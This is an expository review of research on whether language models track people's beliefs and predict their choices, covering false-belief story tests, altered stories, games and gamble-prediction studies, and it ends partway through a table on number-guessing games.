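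Some of Saxena and colleagues' results suggest that the models have problems beyond failing to use a belief. The questions in DynToM are about how a person's mental states change over a series of scenes, and each has seven or eight options. When the researchers gave the models a table of the correct mental states, Qwen 2.5 7B still scored only 42.2%, Llama 3.1 8B 22.0% and GPT-oss-20B 14.5%, the last of which is close to guessing. The gap between explicit and applied questions also varied between tests. It ranged from 21 to 72 points on SimpleToM, but was never more than 8.5 points on OpenToM and was slightly negative in one case. OpenToM's explicit questions are about attitudes and its applied ones about beliefs, so the comparison is looser, but a large gap is clearly not a fixed property of a model.

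### The same problem in a room and at a film festival

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, set a stricter standard by arguing that a theory of mind has to be a theory, meaning one set of principles that links mental states to acts. Such a theory would be coherent (it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically), abstract (it gives the same answer when only the surface of a problem changes) and consistent (its predictions of acts agree with its explanations of them). They tested GPT-4o for all three in November 2024.

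Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o for coherence with stories about Jason, who stands in one corner of a room beside a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has a belief about the contents of each, which may be wrong, and he either likes both fruits or dislikes one of them. The researchers wrote out all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, asked which container Jason would open, and recorded the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to "box" and "basket".

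They compared the answers with those of a simple program that weighs Jason's beliefs and desires against the effort of walking, and with versions that ignore some of these factors. GPT-4o's answers matched the full program best. The task is easy, though. Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing but a fruit he dislikes and the basket holds one he likes. That is true in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so "box" is right 85% of the time. Still, GPT-4o's answers were a worse match for a program that always answers "box", so some of them correctly had Jason cross the room.

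Muchovej and colleagues tested abstractness by moving the same problem to a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. The character doesn't speak the language and has only beliefs about whether each film is an action film, a romance or both. Waiting replaces walking and genres replace fruit, so every case in the room has an exact counterpart at the festival.

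If a model applied one set of principles, its answers to matching cases should have a correlation near 1. The correlation for predicted acts was 0.48. The researchers also told GPT-4o what the character did and asked it to infer the beliefs or desires behind the act. Inferred beliefs correlated at 0.78 between the two worlds, and inferred desires at only 0.18. When GPT-4o had to infer both at once, the correlation was 0.39.

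The low figure for acts may partly reflect the set-up. A person might well treat a wait of an hour and a half differently from a short walk, and it would be sensible for a model to do the same. Correlations also tend to be unstable when nearly all the right answers are the same, because they depend on a few exceptions. Muchovej and colleagues chose not to use people as the standard, so it is unclear how close people's correlations would come to 1. The difference between beliefs and desires is harder to explain away, since the same change of setting affected both.

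The third study compared forward and inverse modelling within each world. Suppose Jason believes that the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples, and he walks to the basket. He may dislike oranges, dislike apples or like both. Suppose also that a model gives this walk a probability of 0.9 if he dislikes oranges and 0.1 in either of the other cases. If the three cases were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives an 82% probability that he dislikes oranges (0.9/1.1). If the model then answers that Jason probably likes both fruits, its answer is inconsistent with its own predictions.

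Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's explanations with the ones its own predictions implied. They then used a more lenient check, in which they fed each inferred belief or desire back into the prediction task to see whether GPT-4o would predict the act it had just explained. An explanation could pass this check even if it was wrong about Jason. GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect agreement on both checks, in both worlds. The researchers conclude that its predictions and explanations are unrelated, which goes too far, because two sets of answers can disagree often and still be related. But the results are evidence against a single model of Jason having produced both.

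Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to perform similarly, but they tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and current models are far more capable.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Someone who correctly predicts that Mary will pay for the chips may still fail to stop her. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others' behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to theirs functional theory of mind. This distinction differs from the one between explicit and applied theory of mind, because predicting that Mary will pay is applied but still only literal. Warning her before she reaches the cashier would be functional.

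Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move, such as rock. After a few rounds, the right reply to rock is paper every time. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measured regret, the best possible score per round minus the model's score per round. Always playing paper against rock gives a regret of 0, and playing at random gives about 1.

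Llama 2 70B predicted its opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97, about the same as if it had played at random. If it had chosen the best reply to each of its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. Playing the three moves equally often is the standard strategy against a clever opponent, and the models may have reproduced it regardless of the opponent they faced. Even when Riemer and colleagues told the newer Llama 3 70B what the opponent was about to play, its regret was 0.24. A simple program that learned the game by trial and error had a regret of 0.08.

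The high prediction scores are less impressive than they seem because they came from prompts in which the model continued a record of the game. After a long run of "rock", any text predictor can easily guess another "rock". When the researchers instead asked another model, Mixtral, for the prediction as a question, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. Some of these models may have represented little about the opponent that they could use to choose a move.

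By contrast, a small reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 played well without predicting well. Its regret was only 0.07, although it predicted just 63.7% of the opponent's moves. Against an opponent whose moves depended on the model's, it did almost as badly as random play, with a regret of 0.91.

These models are old or small, but two studies from 2026 report related failures. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models failed to turn their beliefs into the best action even when they had already stated those beliefs. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that take both images and text, and found that instructing them to reason about others' minds at a particular depth did not reliably change their behaviour in the expected way.

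### Frontier models in 2026

The strongest recent models do much better, and they differ from each other. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-6.1 Sol and three smaller Qwen models. In one task, several people move objects around a house, and some of them miss what the others do. The model reads the whole history and predicts where a particular person would go to fetch an object, given what that person believes. The task resembles the story of Maya's keys, with a much longer plot.

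Claude named the right place in 87.6% of cases, Gemini in 86.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83.9%. When Yin and colleagues supplied the person's beliefs, all three were right every time, much as reminders had helped older models. Gemini is the clearest example of a model failing to use beliefs it could state. When asked, it stated every belief correctly in 203 of the 218 cases, but in 26 of those 203 it named the wrong place in a separate conversation.

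Claude had more trouble with the beliefs themselves, especially with leaving outdated beliefs unchanged. It got 36% of beliefs wrong when they should have stayed the same because the person had learned nothing new, but only 8% when they should have changed. GPT-6.1 Sol had more trouble with beliefs that should have changed, getting 16% of them wrong, compared with 4% of those that should have stayed the same.

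In a second task, five people have to fit five meetings into 16 slots, but some of them have missed changes to the others' calendars. The model has to draw up the best timetable according to what one person knows, even if it wouldn't work in reality. In matched cases, Claude stated everyone's beliefs perfectly but found a best plan only 67.9% of the time, while Gemini always found one. Most of Claude's errors probably came from the difficulty of scheduling itself rather than the gap seen in SimpleToM, because Claude still reached only 77% to 81% when given the correct beliefs, depending on their format.

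*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) reports a bleaker result. The researchers put groups of AI agents in a simulated house, gave each agent private information, and limited the messages they could send. On the hard set of tasks, none of seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, completed any task in all three attempts, although they averaged 45% on questions about what their partners knew. These results aren't directly comparable, because the first requires success in all three attempts and the second is an average over single attempts. When the questions also had to be answered correctly in all three attempts, scores ranged from 2.5% to 37.5%. The researchers had also generated the hard tasks largely from examples that current models failed. On the standard set, Gemini Flash showed the opposite pattern, completing the task in 42.5% of attempts but answering the questions correctly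 in only 27.5%.

Juneja and colleagues then read 40 failures and attributed 37 of them to poor handling of who knew what. In one, the only agent that knew which cabinet to use had a way to tell its partners, but didn't do so until they had put the object on the wrong one and used up their messages.

Results on real conversations are more mixed. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on transcripts of counselling, emotional support and appeals for charity. Most models chose the right description of a speaker's beliefs, wishes or feelings at least 80% of the time. The models then had to pick what came next in the conversation from four options, given only a description of the speaker's mental state. Most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%, and giving its reasoning to weaker models raised their scores by up to 76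 points.

An expert answered all 20 items in a sample correctly, so the task is possible. It is also unusual, since people rarely have to predict a conversation they can't see, and the models improved steadily as Yadav and colleagues restored the missing dialogue. The researchers kept only 54% of these questions after human checkers reviewed them, which suggests that ordinary readers also found many of them hard. Still, Gemini's score shows that a language model can work out what someone says next from a description of their state of mind.

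### Characters who always act sensibly

Most of these tests have a single right answer because they assume a sensible character. Mary doesn't know about the mould, so the expected answer is that she pays, but a real Mary might put the can back because she has remembered her diet, or leave the queue because it is too long. Jason likes both fruits, so he is expected to take one from the nearer box. A model that gives some probability to his walking to the basket agrees less well with the program used as the standard, though for many real people that probability would be correct. People switch between lotteries when asked the same question three times in a row, and they probably do the same with fruit.

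The judgment questions also assume that people agree about what is reasonable. In one story, William has an infected spider bite under his clothes, and a coworker who doesn't know this invites him to a volleyball tournament and expects him to accept enthusiastically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called this unreasonable, partly because the coworker hadn't considered that William might have reasons to decline. The official answer is that the coworker behaved reasonably. Most people would probably agree, but Claude's objection isn't absurd, and it doesn't depend on confusing who knew about the bite. The crowdworkers who approved the stories checked which acts were likely, not which were reasonable. People who later answered questions about 50 of the stories did well on judgments, so disagreements about what is reasonable can't explain scores of 10%, but they may explain some of the remaining errors in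 better models.

The age of the models also limits these findings. Saxena and colleagues used models with 7 to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which are small by current standards, and they leave open whether the gap persists in larger ones. The 2026 tests of frontier models used different tasks, so we can't tell from them how far the gap on SimpleToM has closed since GPT-5.

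The SimpleToM stories also give their characters no past. Each story is two sentences long, too short to show that Mary complains in every shop she enters, or that she is bold with strangers but timid with anyone behind a counter. A model could answer all three questions about her correctly without being able to represent an if-then pattern. A test of that ability would describe how she behaved in several situations, then score the probability the model gives to each of her possible actions in the next one.

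## Familiar stories with small changes

Psychologists have used false-belief tasks since the early 1980s, and the best-known versions appear in many textbooks, articles and web pages. A language model's training data probably includes them many times, so the model could answer correctly by recalling how such stories usually go. To check for this, researchers take a familiar story and change a detail so that the answer reverses. In the story of Maya's keys, the coat pocket might become a glass bowl by the door. Maya would then see the keys as she came in, so a model that still predicts she will look in the drawer is following the original story and ignoring the change.

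### The transparent bag

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside it, and reads the label. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied by changing the story in ways that should stop Sam from expecting chocolate. He then recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" as the ending of "She believes that the bag is full of" and of "She loves eating". The second sentence followed a remark that Sam was delighted to have found the bag.

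| Version of the story | "She believes that the bag is full of" | "She loves eating" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |

The changes hardly affected the first sentence, as the Bayesian account of familiar answers would predict, since the character believes the label in nearly every such story. The transparent bag did affect the second sentence, where GPT-3.5 now preferred "popcorn". But Ullman had at first reported "chocolate" here too, and later traced the difference to an extra space in his prompt.

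Ullman also changed a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Both men later come back. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself. The altered story confusingly says that neither man knows what happened while he was away, but Mark still has no reason to think the cat is back in the basket.

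### Knowing about bags and knowing about minds

A model might fail with the transparent bag because it has learned too little about bags. Keller and Eisenmann point out that language models learn about the world through text and have never seen a transparent bag. If that is why a model fails, the error is weak evidence of how well it reasons about other people.

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) tested this by spelling out one step of the reasoning at a time. GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) completed each of 14 stories about transparent containers with misleading labels 20 times. It was right 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container after reading the label raised the score to 40%, and adding that she also recognised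 what was inside raised it to 90%.

The extra sentence might have helped only by putting more words between the label and the question. To test this, Pi and colleagues tried a version in which the character "recognizes what it says", meaning the label, and GPT-4 scored only 27%. GPT-4 scored 56% when the character visualised the contents instead of recognising them.

These results don't support the simplest form of the objection, because explaining what "transparent" means didn't help. GPT-4 seems to have missed the step from seeing a thing to knowing what it is. That step involves both objects and minds, and Pi and colleagues themselves say it is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. The added sentence that helped most also comes close to stating what the character believes, as the reminders did in SimpleToM. But Pi and colleagues make a good point against the view that GPT-4 was only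 matching patterns. The sentences that helped didn't make the stories more like the familiar version, so resemblance to training examples can't explain the improvement.

### Ten kinds of change

Ullman tried a handful of stories on one model. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) turned the method into a systematic test in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*. They wrote seven scenarios and altered each in up to ten ways, half of them taken from Ullman, which gave 68 stories and 1,088 questions.

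Some of the new changes keep the false belief but make it harder to infer. In one story, Esther receives a gift box and can tell by shaking it that it holds something small, such as chocolate truffles or licorice. The card is from her parents, who are sure she will like the present. She once told them that truffles are the only sweets she enjoys. The box contains licorice, but Esther should expect truffles. In other stories, a known trickster gives false information, or an object changes by itself. The questions also cover characters who have been told the truth or who find the container open, so a model that attributes a false belief to everyone would get those questions wrong.

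All six models did much worse on the altered stories than on the standard ones. The models were Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Vicuna 33B, Yi 34B, Mixtral 8x7B and DBRX, all released in 2023 or 2024, so the results apply to an earlier generation of models.

Nickel and colleagues also compared direct answers with chain-of-thought, in which the model stated what the character believed after each sentence of the story. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy overall but lowered it for some kinds of change to the story. To see whether the written steps mattered, the researchers marked the correct belief at every point in every story and compared the model's steps with its final answer. For example, in a story about a closed bag of sweets labelled "vegetables", a model might wrongly write that Esther believes the bag holds sweets before she has read the label, then switch to vegetables when she reads it and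 still give the right final answer.

For most kinds of change, models tended to answer correctly when their reasoning steps were correct. Nickel and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning contributed to the answer. The correlation only partly supports that conclusion, because an easy story would make both the steps and the answer more likely to be right. The researchers also left out reasoning models because they couldn't make them write their steps in the required format.

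### Reasoning models and rewritten stories

Reasoning models have done better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, because the originals may since have entered the training data. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini, and Claude with and without reasoning. An answer earned full credit if it and its explanation were both right, and half credit if it came close or the model corrected itself afterwards.

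In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes a label, and then reads "nike shoes" on it. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, giving the reason that the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. With reasoning, it answered correctly the first time. On ten questions based on five of Ullman's changes, Claude scored ten points with reasoning and seven without. GPT-5 scored eight and a half, and the other two models scored nine each.

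Every model failed or nearly failed on two further changes. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The expected answer is that Adu will see the flower on the suitcase when he returns. Claude reasoned that this was a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. In the other story, a flower is moved from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium. GPT-5 got half credit on both questions about the aquarium, and no model got anything else right in either story.

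De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are hard because answering requires picturing the room. A simpler explanation may be the wording. Ullman's version of the first story says that John looks around the room when he comes back, but the new version says only that Adu enters and doesn't know what happened. For a moment Adu may well still think the flower is on the chest, and the phrase "look for" suggests he hasn't spotted it yet. Without human scores on the new stories, it is unclear how many people would give the expected answer.

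The researchers conclude that training in reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and doesn't give them a new way of thinking about minds. Claude's correction about the shoe box fits this reading, as does earlier work on other tasks, which found that reasoning models rarely solve problems their base models couldn't solve in enough attempts. But Claude with its reasoning switched off is not a base model, and there was only one story for each change. A better test would give the same stories many times to a reasoning model and to the base model it came from, and check whether the base model ever answers correctly.

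### Characters who know the truth

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) which suggest that reasoning can increase a familiar story's influence on a model's answers. The test was ParaphrasedToMi, a set of reworded stories about moved objects. The character has a false belief about where the object is in half of the stories and a true belief in the rest.

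| Model | Accuracy when the belief is false | Accuracy when the belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

The "effort" setting controls how long the model reasons. As o3-mini reasoned for longer, its average over the two kinds of story stayed at about 64%, but it became almost perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones. At high effort, it came close to the scores of a program that treats every character as mistaken, which would get 100% on false beliefs and 0% on true ones. The full o1 model didn't follow this trend. Its accuracy on true beliefs rose from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort, still far below its 97% on false beliefs.

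If these models were tested only on false beliefs, reasoning would seem to have nearly solved the problem. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and the frontier models of 2026 track beliefs much better.

### How far word statistics go

If a model trained only to predict text shows some human tendency, patterns in text are enough to produce it. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* to ask how much of people's performance on false-belief tasks could come from language alone. They tested 41 open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families.

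In one of their stories, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge. In a matching version, David is there when she moves it. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or a similar sentence about where he looks for it. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to "garage" and "fridge". Each of the 12 scenarios had 16 versions, which also varied the order in which the story mentioned the two places.

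Only 14 of the 41 models reliably changed their probabilities depending on whether the character had seen the object being moved. A model can make this change and still answer wrongly. For example, it might favour "garage" by 9 to 1 when David doesn't see the wine go into the fridge, and still favour it by 2 to 1 when he does. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%. In an earlier study, 613 people each read one of the stories and were right 82.7% of the time.

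Larger models generally scored higher, by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in size. But the seven bigger models that Trott and colleagues tested separately, most with about 70 billion parameters, scored at most 73.4%.

Knowing whether David had seen the wine move made people's answers much easier to predict, even when a model's probabilities were already taken into account. This held for all 41 models, so word statistics don't fully explain people's answers. What a character knew also affected people's answers more than any model's.

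Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics account for some of people's sensitivity to what others know, but so far not all of it. If a model shows an effect, text must be enough to teach it, but a better text predictor might still learn effects that these models don't show. The study left out the strongest commercial models because their makers don't disclose how they trained them. Those models could well beat 82.7%, but it would be hard to tell whether this came from text prediction or from later training.

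### Small changes to the question

People and models did respond alike to one change in wording. Both chose the old location more often when the sentence was about where David "thinks" the wine is than when it was about where he "looks for" it, and the effect was about as large in people as in the typical model. This is probably because "thinks" hints at a mistake. Someone who says "David thinks the party is on Friday" often means that it isn't. A model could learn this from how people use the word, without working out what David has seen.

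GPT-3.5 had shown the same tendency in Ullman's stories. It gave the basket a probability of 99% when asked where Mark thought the cat was, but 54% when asked where he would look. Some of the gap between explicit and applied theory of mind could therefore come from whether the question uses "think" or "look".

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4's answers depended on how a question was worded. In one story, Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible, not realising that the friend has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't make this clear. When asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, it was right every time. GPT-4 could therefore work out the likelier state of mind, but hadn't committed to it when asked the original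 question. Llama 2 70B did better than people on that question, to which the right answer is always no. This advantage proved illusory when the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and they suspect that the model was biased towards saying that people don't know things.

Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) describes a larger study of belief questions, led by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou. The researchers gave 24 models questions about 1,000 statements, half of them false. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that models often failed to confirm that a user held a false belief the user had just stated. Accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones for GPT-4o, and from over 90% to 14.4% for DeepSeek-R1. When the question changed from "Do I believe" to "Do I really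 believe", Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6%.

Dolan reports that this may show superficial pattern matching. However, "really" can change what a question means. A person who asks "Do I really believe that?" may be inviting doubt about their own sincerity, and a careful listener might hesitate too. The comparison between users' beliefs and other people's is more informative. The newer models were right about 95% of the false beliefs held by third parties such as "James" or "Mary", but only 62.6% of those held by the user. So they could represent false beliefs, but did so less reliably when the user held them. Training models to correct users' factual mistakes could explain this gap. All the models that Dolan names have since been superseded.

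### Reading failures and successes

Ullman argues that a few telling failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine correctly multiplies 5 by 5 and 3 by 7 but can't multiply 213 by 261, one shouldn't average its scores, because it has probably memorised a table. The comparison works well when the harder problem needs only more of the same skill, but the altered stories often need other knowledge too, such as what a person will notice on entering a room.

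People's mistakes also weaken the argument. Strachan and colleagues gave Ullman's altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the changes, including the transparent container, as Pi and colleagues note. Since people do have theory of mind, failing such an item can't by itself prove that a model lacks it. People may have skimmed past the word "transparent", or assumed that a story about a label must be about being misled by it. Strachan and colleagues couldn't tell whether people and models had stuck to the familiar script or overlooked the physics.

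A model's failure is more informative when nearly everyone gets the item right, as they presumably would if asked where Mark thinks the cat is after he has moved it himself. Such a failure shows that the model's success on the familiar version didn't depend on a general ability to track what people know. Finding out which step went wrong takes further changes like those Pi and colleagues made.

Success on a new altered story shows that the model didn't simply repeat the familiar answer. It is weaker evidence if the changes have been published, since a later model may have trained on them. This is partly why Ullman declined to provide a systematic set of altered stories. Studdiford and Lupyan (2025) found in *Wrong for the Right Reason?* that models can also answer questions about everyday situations correctly for the wrong reason. They add that when a model makes a serious error because it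 misread the situation, the error is often human-like.

Games avoid some of these problems because the opponent's behaviour can change from round to round. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk. Their opponent was a program that played the employer, chose whether to inspect, and adapted to the player. GPT-5, tested in 2025, earned about as much as people did. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less, but its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 when the researchers had it predict the employer's move before each choice, even though its predictions were wrong more than half the time. Players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so Gemini may have gained by becoming harder to exploit rather than by understanding its opponent.

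A model meant to forecast people's answers also has to predict their errors. In Trott and colleagues' study, about one in six of people's answers was wrong, and some stories misled people more than others. A model that got every story right would not predict these errors. A version of OLMo 2 13B came closest to people's pattern of answers, accounting for 26% of the variation between stories.

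## Model predictions compared with recorded human choices

The people who made up the stories for the story tests also wrote the official answers. Records of real choices show only how many people chose each option, and a model can try to predict those numbers. Psychologists have collected many such records for gambles, partly because a simple rule gives the best choice for someone who only wants to make as much money as possible.

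The rule uses expected value, the sum of a gamble's payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone can have $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The certain option has an expected value of $4, and the gamble's is 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $0 = $5. Someone who always maximises expected value would therefore gamble every time, even if the certain amount rose to $4.99. But many people prefer the $4 to the risk of getting nothing, and some who gamble today would take the $4 tomorrow.

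### Predicting 9,831 choices between gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares model predictions with human choices from choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles. For each problem, at least 15 people made five choices each. The researchers used 9,831 of the problems, leaving out those that hid the probabilities or gave participants no feedback.

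The models, all from 2024, were given three tasks: predict which gamble a person would choose, predict what percentage of a group would choose each gamble, and choose a gamble themselves as simulated participants. The table shows how well the models predicted one person's choice when they used chain-of-thought.

| Model | Correlation with the value-maximising choice | Correlation with people's choices |
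|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

The published error figures imply that GPT-4o predicted people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97% of problems, while most people chose it in about 74%. The other two tasks gave similar results. GPT-4o's answers correlated with the value-maximising choice at 0.85 when it predicted percentages and at 0.93 when it chose for itself.

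The 0.61 correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices is a little better than it looks. With chain-of-thought, the model gave one yes-or-no answer per problem, and such answers can't correlate perfectly with the percentages of people who made each choice. If those percentages were spread evenly from 0 to 100, predicting the majority's choice correctly every time would give a correlation of only 0.87.

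The wording of the task may also have contributed to the result. The prompt described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which, taken literally, is a good reason to predict the value-maximising choice. It also stated that participants received 10% of their winnings as a bonus, and no bonus if they lost. In a choice between $1 for certain and a coin flip that wins or loses $20, the $1 has the higher expected value, but the expected bonus is 10 cents for the $1 and $1 for the coin flip. Someone who departs from expected value in problems like this may therefore earn more.

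### Quick answers and monkeys

Without chain-of-thought, the models' predictions were further from expected value but no closer to people's choices. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the value-maximising choice fell from 0.93 to 0.41, and its correlation with people's choices fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.60. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of decision-making to its answers without chain-of-thought. In the best-fitting theory, the model usually used the stated probabilities but sometimes treated all outcomes as equally likely, which can reverse a prediction. For example, a 10% chance of $30 has an expected value of $3, so it is worse than a certain $5. If $30 and nothing are treated as equally likely, the gamble seems to be worth $15 and looks better than the $5.

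The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict what a monkey would choose. With chain-of-thought, these predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the value-maximising choice, against 0.96 to 0.97 when the prompt described a man or woman of a given age. Yet the monkey predictions matched real people's choices better than the predictions about people did, with a correlation of 0.63 against 0.53 to 0.55. Random mistakes would have lowered both correlations, so the monkey's predicted departures from expected value must have partly occurred on the same problems as people's. Without chain-of-thought, the monkey predictions no longer matched people's choices better.

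### Inferring what someone likes

Liu and colleagues tested inverse modelling with an experiment that Jern, Lucas and Kemp published in 2017. Participants saw 47 choices between bags of candy and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular candy. For example, choosing a bag with one black candy over a bag with four other candies suggests a strong preference for black candy, while taking the only bag on offer reveals nothing about preference.

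The standard theory of such inferences assumes that people usually choose what they value more, but not always. If U is the total value of the candies in a bag, the probability of choosing bag j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k), where the sum runs over all the bags

An observer can then use Bayes' rule to infer the chooser's values from the choice. Suppose every other candy is worth 1, and the chooser either loves black candy (worth 3) or finds it ordinary (worth 1), with equal probability. Someone who loves it would take the single black candy over the four others 27% of the time, and someone who doesn't would take it 5% of the time. After seeing that choice, the observer should be about 85% sure that the chooser loves black candy.

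The models compared the 47 choices two at a time, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's and 0.95 with the standard theory's. When electric shocks replaced the candies, its correlation with people fell to 0.87, and people followed the theory less closely.

GPT-4o thus interpreted choices much as people do, but mispredicted what people choose. Liu and colleagues explain this by pointing out that people also overestimate each other's rationality. In a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, people predicted that others would be closer to indifferent about risk than they themselves were. A model could learn this assumption from what people write about each other, and human raters who share it might reward the model for it. The explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the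 choices in these 9,831 problems, so we don't know whether GPT-4o overestimated people's rationality more than a person would.

Misjudging how consistently people choose also does less harm in the inverse task. Doubling all the values in the candy example makes the choosers much more consistent and raises the observer's confidence from 85% to 98%, but the choice still ranks as much stronger evidence than taking the only bag on offer. An observer who greatly overestimates people's consistency can therefore often rank the evidence correctly, while a forecaster with the same belief will get many percentages wrong.

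### Two errors in one prediction

A model can overestimate how many people choose the rational option, or predict a single choice for a group that is split. Suppose 40% of a group choose a 50% chance of $10 and the rest take a certain $4. Predicting that 80% will gamble is the first error, predicting that everyone will take the $4 is the second, and predicting that everyone will gamble is both.

Chain-of-thought seems to have worsened the second error. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people's choices, but also the average squared gap between the predicted and actual proportions, from 0.137 to 0.160. The same happened with both Llama models. Their answers without chain-of-thought varied when the researchers repeated the question, which gave a rough sense of how divided people were, but their answers with it hardly varied. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for percentages lowered the squared gap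 to 0.120.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on records from economic games and personality questionnaires. In one task, the model saw a person's moves in other games and predicted their first move in a new one. General-purpose models predicted average behaviour more accurately than models specially trained on behavioural data, but they still underestimated how much people differ.

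Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (November 2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, found the same problem when they asked models to answer a spending survey as 1,000 households. Each persona included details such as age, education, state and income. The survey covered what the household would do with 10% more or 10% less income, with seven options for each. Six of the eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, fitted the real answers worse than a guess that all seven options were equally popular. Gemini 4 Argon and GLM-5.3 Flash did much better.

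Some measures of human likeness hide this error. One compares a random answer from a model with a random answer from a person, and the answer more common among people wins. If 40% of people split a sum of money equally, and no other answer is as common, a model that always splits it equally wins 60% of the comparisons and ties the rest. In the same study, several models scored higher than people on this measure in economic games because they kept giving the typical answer.

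### Guessing how far other people think

In Guess the Number, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If everyone picked at random, the average would be 50 and 33 would win. If everyone worked this out and picked 33, then 22 would win, and so on down to 0. Among ordinary players 0 usually loses because few people follow the reasoning that far, so a good player has to judge how far the others will follow it.

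HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* (December 2025) describes models that played "too smart" and often lost. The models made their own moves, so their expectations of people have to be inferred from the numbers they chose. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for models from 2024, which played each of 16 versions of the game 50 times, with a prompt describing the other players. The table shows average guesses in four 18-player games and the number that would have won, calculated from the human average.

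| Opponents and target | People's average | Winning number | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, half the average | 27.1 | about 13 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 42.1 |
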